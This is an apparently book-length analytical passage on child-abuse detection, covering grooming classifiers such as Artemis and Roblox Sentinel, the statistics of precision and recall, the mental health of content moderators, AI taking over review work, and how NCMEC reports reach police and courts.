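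The study also shows how the base rate affects precision. When An, Ryu and colleagues removed most of the ordinary chats from the test, leaving ten for each grooming chat, precision rose from 47.5% to 81.9% with the same software and the same recall. On a real service, where grooming is rarer, precision would fall. The system flagged about 0.5% of ordinary chats, so if one chat in 10,000 were grooming, a million chats would produce about 99 correct flags and nearly 4,800 wrong ones, a precision of about 2%.

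Even this is probably optimistic, because the ordinary chats in the test averaged only 36 messages, which gave the system few chances to raise a false alarm. Real friends may exchange thousands of messages.

### Project Artemis

Platforms were searching for grooming well before this work. The best-known tool, Microsoft's Project Artemis, grew out of a workshop Microsoft held in November 2018 with staff from the chat and gaming services Kik, The Meet Group, Roblox and Xbox. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds child-safety software, began offering it for free in January 2020. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's new tech scans online chats to catch child predators* (2020) reports that Microsoft had used the underlying techniques on Xbox Live "for years", and that the company called the project "by no means a panacea".

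Microsoft's *Detecting online child grooming for sexual purposes* describes how Artemis analyses past text conversations. Artemis first compares the text with a set of written rules, each covering a certain kind of phrase, and records which rules match. Algorithms then use this record and information about the accounts to estimate what the people are doing (for instance, building a relationship or arranging to meet), how old they are, and whether someone is trying to conceal the contact. The result is a single risk score for the conversation. Each company sets the score at which a conversation goes to a human moderator.

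The scheme's ratings depend partly on whether the participants' ages are known or inferred. A plan to meet in person is an "imminent risk" if one participant is known to be an adult and the other a child. If their ages are only inferred, the same plan is rated one level lower, as an "extreme risk". Microsoft rates a plan between two children as not a major concern in itself.

Moderators can see which written rules matched, and companies can share the rules without sharing any chats. But the rules only find what someone thought to write down, and they need rewriting for every language. In a 2021 survey cited by the European Commission, only a third of the companies that looked for any kind of online child sexual abuse looked for grooming.

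### Where the 88% figure came from

Artemis became important in European politics because of the 88% success rate Microsoft claimed for it. Computer Weekly's *EU plans to police child abuse raise fresh fears over encryption* reported that a leaked draft of the EU's proposed law cited this figure and stated that technology for detecting grooming had reached a "high degree of accuracy".

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) traced the figure to an annex of the Commission's impact assessment, which relied on what Microsoft had reported about its own tool. The service describes the figure as "accuracy (sensitivity)", but sensitivity is another word for recall, which is not the same as accuracy. It found no independent review of the figure and notes that in September 2022 Microsoft itself recommended against using it in EU policy discussions. Microsoft (2020) has since replaced the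 text of its original announcement of Artemis with a notice that the information is out of date.

In the main text of the impact assessment, the Commission gives a second figure, putting the accuracy of grooming detection at "around 90%", and explains that reviewers find 10% of the flagged content not to be illegal. By that definition, the figure is precision. The document therefore uses "accuracy" for two quite different measures, and the numbers are close enough for a reader to confuse them.

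They have very different consequences. The table applies several readings of 88% to a million conversations, of which 100 are grooming.

| What 88% measures | Further assumption | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 5% of innocent conversations flagged | 88 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Recall | 0.1% of innocent conversations flagged | 88 | 1,000 | 8% |
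| All decisions | Equal error rates for grooming and innocent chats | 88 | 119,988 | 0.07% |
| Precision | Recall also 88% | 88 | 12 | 88% |

The 5% error rate in the first row is plausible. Some of the experts whose views the Parliament's researchers collected thought it difficult to get error rates much below 5 to 10%. At 5%, moderators would read about 570 conversations for each case of grooming they found.

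The Commission's 90% could also be right, because a company can raise precision by setting a very high threshold or by checking only conversations in which an adult is probably talking to a child. Either choice leaves more grooming undetected or unchecked. The European Parliamentary Research Service concluded that grooming detectors were not accurate enough for large-scale use and added that companies had mainly tested them in English.

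### Roblox Sentinel

Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, took part in the workshop that led to Artemis and later built a very different system, Sentinel. Sentinel has run on the platform since late 2024, and Roblox released it as open source in August 2025. By then, more than 111 million daily users were sending an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day.

As Roblox describes it, the system works like this:

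1. Sentinel collects text chat in one-minute snapshots and converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It compares the embedding with two indexes. One contains chat from users with a long record of good behaviour. The other contains about 13,000 harmful examples, which moderators took from conversations where they had already found clear violations and acted on them.
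3. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A message closer to the harmful examples gets a higher risk score, and Sentinel drops messages that resemble neither index.
4. Sentinel tracks each user's scores over time and looks for a few high ones among many low ones.
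5. If the pattern is worrying enough, it flags the user to trained analysts, many of them former FBI or CIA agents. Their decisions supply new examples for the indexes.

Sentinel's safe examples come from Roblox, so the system learns the players' slang, which should reduce false alarms. It also needs only a small number of harmful examples, which helps because confirmed grooming is rare. But all 13,000 harmful examples come from cases that somebody caught. Roblox reports that Sentinel also generalises to new patterns, though it gives no figures for how often the system finds grooming unlike the examples in its index.

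In the fourth step, the most original, Sentinel measures the skewness of the scores, a statistic for how lopsided a set of numbers is. One message that resembles the harmful examples is not enough for a flag, because it may be a question plenty of children ask, such as where someone lives. An average would hide the telling messages, because an offender surrounds them with harmless ones. Skewness is the average of the cubed differences between each score and the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing gives the largest differences the most weight.

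The following scores are invented, and each user has sent ten messages.

| User | Message scores | Average | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.26 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.7 |

User A sent two messages that strongly resemble grooming and user B sent none, but their average scores are the same, so no threshold on the average could flag A without also flagging B. Skewness separates them easily because it cubes each score's distance from the mean. Each of A's high scores is 0.64 above the mean, which gives 0.262 when cubed, while each low score is 0.16 below it and gives only −0.004.

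If user A then sends 90 more harmless messages, each scoring 0.1, the average falls to 0.12 but the skewness rises to 6.9, so padding a conversation with small talk makes the high scores stand out more.

User C's single odd message produces a higher skewness than two would, though it is weaker evidence and may be a mistake by the software. A user whose messages nearly all scored high would have a high average but little skewness. Skewness is therefore useful only alongside other measures. Sentinel also flags users whose overall pattern closely resembles the harmful examples, and Roblox requires a continued pattern before a person reviews the case. AI companies face a similar choice between judging each prompt and judging a user's pattern over time.

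In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to NCMEC. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to this proactive approach, and says it often caught these cases before anyone could complain. If that is right, it is a gain, because a child who trusts the offender may never complain.

Roblox has not said how many users Sentinel flagged or how many of those flags the analysts rejected, so nobody outside the company can calculate the system's precision. The 1,200 reports are what remained after human review, and the analysts might have reviewed 2,000 users or 200,000 to find them.

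Users sent 6.1 billion messages a day, or about 1.1 trillion in half a year, which is roughly 920 million for each report. Even if only 111 million users, the number active on a single day, had used the service in that time, wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of them would have left the analysts with 111,000 innocent users to clear. At that number of users, Sentinel could wrongly flag only about one in 92,500 for half of its flags to be right.

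Recall is missing too. The 35% is a share of the cases that Roblox detected, so it would be the same even if Roblox missed nine cases for every one it found. The number of reports also doesn't show how many gave police enough information to begin an investigation.

Publishing the software doesn't fill these gaps, because error rates depend on the examples in the indexes, the thresholds and the chats themselves. However, Roblox could estimate recall by taking the grooming cases it learned of through users' complaints and counting how many Sentinel had already flagged, or would have flagged without the complaint. The estimate would be imperfect, since children may mostly report the more blatant approaches, but it would require no new data and reveal nothing about how to avoid detection.

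## 2014 to 2026: the people who review flagged material

Most detection systems depend on people like Roblox's analysts to judge what the software flags. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that each decision takes roughly 10 to 30 seconds, and a moderator may make thousands in a shift.

### How a review operation runs

Large platforms usually sort flags into queues by the kind of violation, its severity and the software's confidence, rather than having reviewers work through them in the order they arrive. Suspected child abuse goes to a specialist team whose members know the law and are practiced at judging age. They work on locked-down systems because so few people may lawfully handle the files.

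The rule for sorting flagged images determines which child gets help first. Suppose software flags two images. One matches a file that has circulated for ten years, with 99% confidence. The other is new and has an estimated 40% chance of being CSAM, but the child in it may still be living with the abuser. A queue sorted by confidence puts the old image first. If the company instead multiplies confidence by urgency, and treats a child in current danger as ten times as urgent, the new image scores 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the old one scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Reviewers then see the new image first, even though it is more likely than not a false alarm.

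*Integrity Case Study*, by Chaudhuri, Wimmer and colleagues, describes a team at Google that reported images to NCMEC every day, most of which had been circulating for years. To help children who were still being abused, the team needed to find new images. Restrictions on storing CSAM made it difficult to train a classifier to do this, and the work would take staff away from other kinds of CSAM detection. The team gave talks around the company, showing how many children were rescued each year because of its reports and asking for help to raise that number. Senior managers backed the plan, and engineers and data scientists from unrelated teams volunteered. The yearly number of police actions that removed children from high-risk situations rose twelvefold.

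Chaudhuri and colleagues give neither the starting number nor the years, so the rise could be from 10 to 120 or from 500 to 6,000. They also don't separate the effect of the new priorities from that of the extra engineers. Still, the number of children rescued is a better target than the number of reports sent, because a company can send more reports just by matching more copies of old files.

NCMEC sorts its reports in a similar way. It uses fingerprints to identify files that its analysts have already labelled, so they don't have to view them again and have more time for new material. In 2024 it escalated more than 51,000 urgent reports, about one in 400 of those it received. Software can also group near-identical files so that one decision covers them all. In 2023 a viral meme brought NCMEC its first day with a million reports. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) write in *How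 Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* that only automatic clustering made that manageable.

### Checking the reviewers and the filter

Reviewers also make mistakes, so a second reviewer may check a difficult file before the company reports it. Users can appeal removals, which helps reveal wrongful ones but not missed violations, because an offender whose material was missed has no reason to appeal. Auditors re-review a sample of finished decisions, ideally including decisions to leave material up.

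None of these checks finds material that nobody flagged. To find it, a company has to have people label a random sample of everything on the service, and the result depends heavily on the labellers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the share of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, up by about half from 0.06–0.07%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, so the content itself may not have changed.

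Plain random sampling works for violations that make up one item in a thousand. CSAM is far rarer, so a company might sample more heavily just below the match threshold, where misses are most likely. If 20,000 items score in that band and reviewers find five prohibited items in a sample of 1,000, the whole band probably contains about 100. This estimate excludes items that the classifier scored as clearly innocent, where misses remain just as hard to find.

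Meta also publishes a figure it calls enforcement precision. It reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta divides by everything posted, whereas precision is usually calculated by dividing by everything removed. With 200 billion posts, the figure would allow for almost 200 million wrongful removals, and it doesn't show what share of removals were wrong.

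### What the work does to reviewers

Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has listed pictures and film as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but only for people who see them as part of their job. It is harder to establish how many reviewers develop PTSD, mainly because people who feel harmed may be more willing to answer a survey.

Spence's earlier surveys recruited anonymous volunteers online, so the researchers could not tell how many people had ignored the invitation or whether everyone who answered was a moderator. In these surveys, 34.6% of respondents had moderate to severe psychological distress. Spence and DeMarco then surveyed a single company that moderates content for the entertainment industry, and 160 of its roughly 200 moderators replied. Because so few were missing, self-selection could distort the result much less. Of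 those who replied, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress, and a third scored high enough to suggest clinical depression. However, only 34.4% had come across CSAM, and half saw distressing content less than once a week, so a team that reviews only child abuse material could well be worse off.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires designed specifically for PTSD and depression. Both of its samples were volunteers, mostly people who had answered an e-mail. The first was 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, about two thirds of whom had reviewed material showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. Of the 166, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression. More than two thirds had at least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches or stomach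 trouble.

The second sample was 19 moderators in the Seattle area, compared with 26 technology-support workers and data labellers of similar age, pay and hours. Trained interviewers assessed everyone. Five moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. The questionnaire is a screening test, and like a CSAM classifier it can produce many false positives. The PTSD rate in the international sample may be too high for the same reason. The interviewers did find that moderators were eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder, but the groups were so small that this means about six moderators and one person in the comparison group.

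Far higher rates come from a court case in Kenya against Meta and Samasource, the outsourcing company that employed Facebook's moderators there. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with PTSD and other conditions. Their lawyers filed his reports with a Nairobi court on 4 December 2024 (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content* reports that the PTSD symptoms were severe in 81% of cases. Kanyanya examined the moderators about a year after they had stopped moderating and described many of them as "still in a precarious emotional state" in an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

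| Who took part | How they came to take part | What was measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence's earlier surveys | Anonymous online volunteers | Moderate to severe distress, by questionnaire | 34.6% |
| 160 moderators (Spence and DeMarco) | 80% of one company's moderators | Moderate to severe distress, by questionnaire | 24.4% |
| 166 moderators in four countries (Gauthier and colleagues) | Volunteers | Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% |
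| 19 US moderators (Gauthier and colleagues) | Volunteers | Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26.3% |
| The same 19 | Volunteers | PTSD, by clinical interview | 5.3% |
| More than 140 former moderators in Kenya | Claimants in a lawsuit | Severe PTSD symptoms, by medical examination | 81% |

A psychiatrist's examination is normally better evidence than a questionnaire. But the Kenyan moderators were suing, and their own lawyers submitted the reports, so the 81% figure can't be generalized to all moderators. It may still be accurate for this group, who worked in harsh conditions for much less money than their American counterparts.

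Facebook had already settled with moderators in the United States. Selena Scola, a former moderator with PTSD, sued the company in 2018, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $52 million to a group of 11,250 people. Each would get at least $1,000, and those with a PTSD diagnosis up to $50,000, according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Agrees to Pay $52 Million in Settlement With Moderators*. That averages about $4,600 per person before any legal fees. The moderators' lawyers thought about half the group might qualify for more than the minimum, Law & Crime reported, but nobody had examined the group.

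The lawsuit claimed that Facebook had helped draft safety standards for this work and then failed to apply them. Simpluris lists counselling and changes to the size, colour, resolution and sound of disturbing material among those standards. Facebook denied wrongdoing. The settlement required its contractors to offer sessions with licensed counsellors and also required safer review tools, according to PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators*.

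### Do the protective measures work?

Researchers have tested several ways of making images less distressing to review. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) describes an early study design in which paid online workers would sort a mix of harmless and adult images, some of them blurred. The researchers planned to measure the workers' accuracy, their comfort, and how usable they found the system.

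Later results are fairly encouraging. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a study in which greyscale and blurring improved the mood of people reviewing images without making their decisions less accurate. Moderators also felt less distress when they could choose which parts of a blurred image to reveal. Accuracy also stayed about the same when video was blurred or shown in greyscale, and participants found that a cartoon-style filter helped reduce negative emotions. Looking at cute and relaxing pictures during breaks did not help moderators who were reviewing sexist, racist and threatening text.

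The effect on reviewing speed is less clear. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), a paper on uplifting pictures, raises the possibility that such pictures make moderators more careful, and therefore slower but more accurate. If a tool adds three seconds to a ten-second decision, the company needs 30% more reviewers or has to leave more of the queue unreviewed.

Hardly anyone outside the companies and hotlines can legally repeat these tests with CSAM. Blurring might interfere more with reviewing CSAM than with reviewing the material tested, because a reviewer deciding whether someone is 17 or 18 needs the details that a blur removes. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues treat reducing human exposure as an open problem and note that evaluating features such as blurring requires studies with the companies that use them.

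The evidence on limiting exposure is mixed. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it even less often scored almost the same as the weekly or monthly group. Gauthier and colleagues found that hours per day spent on such content did not significantly predict PTSD or depression in their international sample. Distress over intrusive memories predicted both, but that distress is itself close to being a symptom. A poor workplace culture predicted depression.

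These findings are compatible if seeing the material every day wears people down almost as much at two hours a day as at four. Giving reviewers whole days away from it would then help more than shortening their daily exposure. But this is still a guess, because neither study assigned moderators to different schedules.

The evidence for counselling is also mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (the kind that comes from other people's suffering), but their general distress was not significantly lower. The most distressed people may also be the most likely to seek counselling, which would hide some of its benefit. Moderators who doubted that counselling was confidential were considerably more distressed than the rest. They might just worry more about everything, but an employer could test this at little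 cost by keeping the counsellors independent of managers.

### Language models take over the first review

Over the past two years the largest platforms have begun to replace human reviewers with AI. TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. The rest could still be as many as 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day, not counting videos that a person checked and decided to keep.

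Ireland and Spain are losing hundreds more jobs. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the companies are turning to AI and also moving part of the work elsewhere, so AI doesn't account for all of these cuts.

Meta said in March 2026 that it would use fewer outside contractors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI was doing half of Meta's review tasks. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that Meta aims to raise that share to 90% by the end of the year. The target is for review work, although the headline refers to staff. It applies only to specific content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

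Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and work in areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales (Meta, 2026). People would make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to police.

Meta's evidence that the models are ready comes from its own early tests. It says its AI caught twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, since catching twice as much could mean going from 10% of violations to 20% or from 45% to 90%. Meta doesn't explain who decided which answers were right, and none of the results in its announcement is for CSAM.

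The announcement also doesn't report how often the models agreed with expert reviewers. Interpreting that rate would require knowing how often the experts agree with one another. The Dutch police reviewers disagreed about some files, and a model that agreed with each of them as often as they agreed with one another might be no worse than an additional reviewer.

heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that some Meta employees think the company is moving too fast. They complain that the models block or hide harmless content and that Meta doesn't measure performance adequately. Meta rejects the criticism. The article also says that Meta trained the models partly on decisions human reviewers made in appeals. As people review less, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train and test its models.

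People are meant to keep handling appeals, but they don't always seem to. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. Meta had promised that people would play a "key role" in such appeals, but that doesn't guarantee that a person will read each one. An appeal to the same model, or a similar one, is a weak check because whatever caused the first error may well cause it again.

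Random sampling has the same weakness when AI labels the sample. Meta is starting to use AI to help estimate how common violating content is. If the model that labels the sample misses the same violations as the model that filters the service, the estimate will leave them out. People therefore need to review at least part of the sample.

### What is left for people

Companies often say automation relieves reviewers, and for some of the work it does, because nobody has to look again at a file that matches a confirmed fingerprint. Kelley and colleagues, most of them at Google, held workshops with 43 trust and safety experts in 2024 and early 2025. The experts expected AI to reduce moderators' exposure to the most traumatic material by handling detection and prioritisation. One hoped it would take away "a lot of the grunt work" and leave people more capacity for hard decisions.

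Other participants were less keen on a job consisting only of hard decisions. One used to want automation to handle the easy 95% of cases, but admitted, "I really like hitting the ban button easily." New moderators also learn from easy cases, which help a team agree on where its limits are. Another participant worried that managers would see cheap software handling the obvious abuse while people puzzled over coded or ambiguous posts, and conclude that they didn't need the people. These are opinions rather than measurements, though the participants know the work well.

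Better software can make an individual reviewer's day worse. In the opening example, a detector checked a million items and produced 90 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. Suppose a better detector cuts the wrong flags to 10. Reviewers as a group still see 90 abusive images, but among 100 items instead of about 1,090. A reviewer who gets through 1,000 items a day would see about 83 abusive images with the old detector and 900 with the new one. The company needs far fewer reviewers, but each has a much worse job unless the company also shortens the time they spend on it. Total exposure falls only if the software confirms some cases without human review, and nobody would then catch its mistakes in those cases.

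AI has also created a new group of people who have to look at such material. Red-teamers test AI models by trying to make them produce harmful output. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that, unlike moderators, they have to generate the disturbing content themselves. A child-safety expert in the paper's workshops found it hard to think like an offender and then see the model produce the content.

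The other worry is that reviewers will come to accept whatever the software suggests. The best evidence in this field is indirect. The Dutch police reviewers agreed more when they could see each other's votes, perhaps partly out of deference, but those votes came from colleagues, not software. Still, a reviewer with ten seconds to decide and a long queue has strong reason to accept a high-confidence score, and if the software is usually right, doing so will seldom get the reviewer into trouble.

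A company can find out how much its reviewers defer to the software by hiding the software's verdict from them in a random share of cases. If they disagree with the software much more often when they can't see its verdict, much of their usual agreement is deference. The company can also slip in items with known answers, including some that the software got wrong. Both methods take up reviewer time, which the move to AI was supposed to save. An AI provider that has one model pre-sort the conversations another has flagged would also have to spend reviewer time on these checks.

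## 2016 to 2026: what becomes of the reports

A company sends a report to the CyberTipline once its reviewers confirm a file or it decides to trust an automatic match. Large companies send reports using software, and some smaller ones fill in a form by hand. NCMEC tells companies that only the type of incident and its date and time are required. A company can leave out the user's name and location, the conversation around a file, and whether anyone looked at the file.

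### From the company to a detective

Suppose a platform reports that one of its American users uploaded a single known image. As Grossman and colleagues describe the process, the report then goes through these steps:

1. NCMEC works out where the user is, often from the internet (IP) address. If its analysts already know the series the image comes from, NCMEC may forward the report within minutes. Other American reports wait for an analyst, typically for a few days.
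2. NCMEC looks for the same e-mail or IP address in earlier reports, so that two police forces don't unknowingly investigate the same person. Belgian police once received more than 500 separate reports about one offender in five months.
3. The report goes to a federal agency or to one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children. A task force investigates the report, passes it to local police whom it has trained, or closes it.
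4. A detective uses subpoenas, which don't require a judge, to get the name and address behind the account. To get the user's messages and files from the platform, the detective needs a warrant.
5. If the evidence is strong enough, police search the home and examine the suspect's devices. This is usually when they find out whether the person has also abused a child.

In some cases, the fourth step used to come too late because platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and a report could take that long to reach a local detective and lead to a warrant. The REPORT Act extended the period to a year (Pfefferkorn, 2024, *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*).

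The task forces received 908,762 reports in 2023. A single detective may be responsible for 2,000 a year, or about eight per working day. One officer doubted that more detectives alone would help, because each case also needs people to carry out searches, interview suspects and examine devices.

In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, according to NCMEC, which sends reports to police in 170 countries and territories. Police in most of these countries have to request further evidence from an American platform through a treaty process. Estimates of the wait range from ten months to two years. The reported material may also be legal where the user lives. Belgium received about 15,000 reports in 2021, and only 40% contained anything that broke Belgian law.

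### Two reports that look the same

Grossman and colleagues found that police were overwhelmed by the number of reports, but that the deeper problem was deciding which to prioritize. Two reports may each describe a person who uploaded one image, yet one investigation finds nothing more and the other finds that the uploader is abusing a child. An officer could not have known from the reports which to investigate first.

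One report of a single image led to five arrests, and an officer said that many of his big cases began with single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. Officers often start with people they recognise, such as registered sex offenders or local teachers, although one interviewee thought that people unknown to the police might deserve more attention. Outside data could help, such as records of IP addresses seen on file-sharing networks where people trade CSAM. In 2020 developers finished a tool for NCMEC that checks whether an IP address in a report has also appeared on these networks, but NCMEC had still not connected it to its systems when Grossman and colleagues asked in late 2023.

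NCMEC counted only 49% of the reports it received in 2022 as actionable, meaning that police had enough information to begin an investigation. The others either lacked information or concerned a viral image that many people had already reported. Companies can supply missing information, but even a complete report of an image that thousands of people shared in outrage will rarely lead to an abuser.

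For 2025, NCMEC counted 18.8 million actionable reports, which it calls referrals, and 4.5 million others, so about 81% were referrals. The two counts add up to more than the 21.3 million reports received, presumably because some went to several agencies. Some of the improvement since 2022 probably comes from a change in how Meta reports viral images, which removed many of them from the count.

Whether a report is actionable also depends on who receives it. One local officer called 90% of his reports "garbage", even though his task force had already selected them. Another, in a department with more staff and money, said very few were truly useless.

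Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest range from 5%, given in testimony to Congress, to 7.6%, given by a single officer. Both cover only reports sent to the task forces, about one in 40 of all reports in 2023. One officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child facing sextortion, in which someone threatens to share sexual images of the victim.

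These percentages don't measure the precision of the companies' detection systems, because an accurate report may lead to no arrest if the offender lives abroad, the platform has deleted the data or nobody has time to investigate. Nobody knows what share of reports would uncover abuse if police investigated all of them, though many interviewees thought it would be higher than 5%.

### Files that nobody has opened

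The Fourth Amendment, which keeps Congress from ordering companies to search, also limits what police may do with the files a company reports. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a search that a private party made on its own initiative, but they need a warrant to go further. Whether police need a warrant to open a reported file can therefore depend on whether an employee opened it first.

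*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) arose after NCMEC opened a user's e-mail and its four attached images, which a platform had reported. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a government entity because of the powers and duties Congress had given it, and that even if it wasn't, it had acted as the government's agent. Opening the e-mail without a warrant was therefore an unlawful search. NCMEC disagrees and considers itself a middleman, but it follows the ruling.

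In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had flagged images attached to Wilson's e-mails, and Google reported them without anyone there opening them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. The trial court allowed this because of a "virtual certainty" that the files were identical to ones a Google employee had earlier identified as CSAM, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Says Warrantless Search of Google Files Automatically Reported to Police* (2021). The Ninth Circuit, in an opinion by Berzon (2021), disagreed and threw out Wilson's conviction. Since nobody at Google had viewed these particular files, the officer had gone further than the company's search, as Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment Contributes* (2021) explains.

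Two other appeals courts, the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, had already ruled the other way. The courts disagreed about whether a software match establishes as much as viewing the file. If the software is reliable, the officer sees only what a Google employee has already seen in another copy. But the Ninth Circuit found that the officer did learn something new by viewing the attachments, as The Federal Docket's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) highlights. The "virtual certainty" also depends on the error rate of the matching software, and Google's software is proprietary.

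Police who search without a warrant can lose the evidence. In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Holmes* (2024), prosecutors argued that a second agent, who was separately investigating one of the tips, would have found the same evidence lawfully. The court said it could only speculate whether she would have obtained a warrant.

After *Ackerman*, NCMEC stopped opening files that the reporting company hadn't viewed, at least in reports bound for American police. In 2023, 40% of the actionable reports with files that went to the task forces contained no file that the company had marked as viewed or publicly available. Federal investigators now tend to get warrants even where the courts might not require them. One task force asks for permission to open the files in hundreds of unrelated reports at once, so that judges don't have to read the same application over and over.

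Judges seem to grant these warrants almost automatically. The federal officials whom Grossman and colleagues interviewed had never heard of a judge refusing one. The requirement therefore mostly delays investigators, but the delay comes before anyone can look at the files and see which cases are urgent.

A company could avoid the problem by having an employee open every file, and two companies told the interviewers that they do. Others want to spare reviewers the harm of looking again at images whose contents the company already knows. Companies also interpret the form differently. Some tick the box for a viewed file if an employee once saw a matching copy, perhaps years earlier. Another leaves it blank when a moderator stops a video at the first sign of abuse, because the box refers to the entire file.

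The courts' rulings also make officials wary of giving companies advice, which a defence lawyer could present as the government directing a search. In calls with new companies, NCMEC explains what makes a report useful, but it avoids putting this in writing, so a company may lose the advice when the employee who took the call leaves. Many companies don't know, for instance, that police need the time zone of an incident. One federal civil servant said that even raising problems with data formats came close to the constitutional limit.

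Companies now have a little more guidance on reporting. In 2024, NCMEC published guidelines on the crimes that the REPORT Act added to companies' reporting duties. That July, the Tech Coalition released a free guide to reporting CSAM. The coalition is a private body, so it has less to fear from defence lawyers.

### Why companies report too much

When a company finds a sexual image of someone who could be 17 or 22, it loses almost nothing by reporting it. If it doesn't report the image and the person turns out to be 17, it may face a fine and a scandal. The law punishes only a knowing and wilful failure to report, so an honest mistake about age shouldn't lead to a fine. But no authority will confirm in advance that an image is legal, and one platform employee pointed out that juries might disagree about the same picture.

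Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee sees a 1% chance that the image shows a minor and a one in 1,000 chance that failing to report a real case would lead to an $850,000 fine. The expected fine for not reporting is 0.01 × 0.001 × $850,000, or $8.50. An automatic report costs far less, so the company reports the image.

If companies send 100,000 such images and police spend five minutes closing each report, the work takes about 8,300 hours, or a year for four officers. About 1,000 of the images would really show minors, so the companies aren't simply being careless. But the police have to check however many doubtful images the companies choose to send.

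Reports of memes add to police workloads. A company can mark a report as a likely meme so police know they can probably ignore it, but some companies never do. If nobody at the company marked the file as viewed either, NCMEC can't open it to check. An officer may then get a warrant and find a picture that people were sharing as a joke.

Neither NCMEC nor the police can easily drop a weak report, and Grossman and colleagues compare the whole process to a game of hot potato. The law requires NCMEC to make every report available to police, who fear both missing a child in danger and being sued. In one case, a six-month gap between a task force receiving a report and the arrest of the children's foster parent led to a lawsuit that settled for $10.5 million. Some local forces have since left the task-force network, and one officer said the risk of lawsuits was part of the reason.

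Some interviewees suspected that NCMEC liked high report totals because they help it ask for money. The evidence for this is mixed. NCMEC does cite the growth in reports when it asks for more resources, but it also told one platform that many of the platform's reports concerned a meme that NCMEC didn't consider CSAM. The platform kept reporting the meme.

Companies also learn little about what happens to their reports. NCMEC's system lets police record the outcome, but busy officers rarely do. Employees of one platform that had sent about five reports in recent years, all checked by hand, said they had never heard back about any. Another company counts how often police follow up with a legal demand for data, as a rough measure of how many of its reports they investigate. Without feedback, a company knows only whether its own reviewers agreed with the software, not which kinds of report help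 the police, so it has little basis for changing its match threshold or the information it sends.

Feedback can also be too gentle. One company's AI tool was automatically reporting many files that it had wrongly identified as CSAM. NCMEC wrote to the company about this, but so kindly that staff didn't realise how serious the problem was. They investigated only when NCMEC told them it would publicly list the company among those whose reports lacked actionable information.

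### The 2026 Senate inquiry

In March 2026 NCMEC criticised eight large companies in a letter to Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The companies sent more than 17 million reports in 2025, 81% of the total. NCMEC complained that companies boast about how many reports they send when millions of those reports lack basic information. Grassley published the findings in April and asked the companies to respond.

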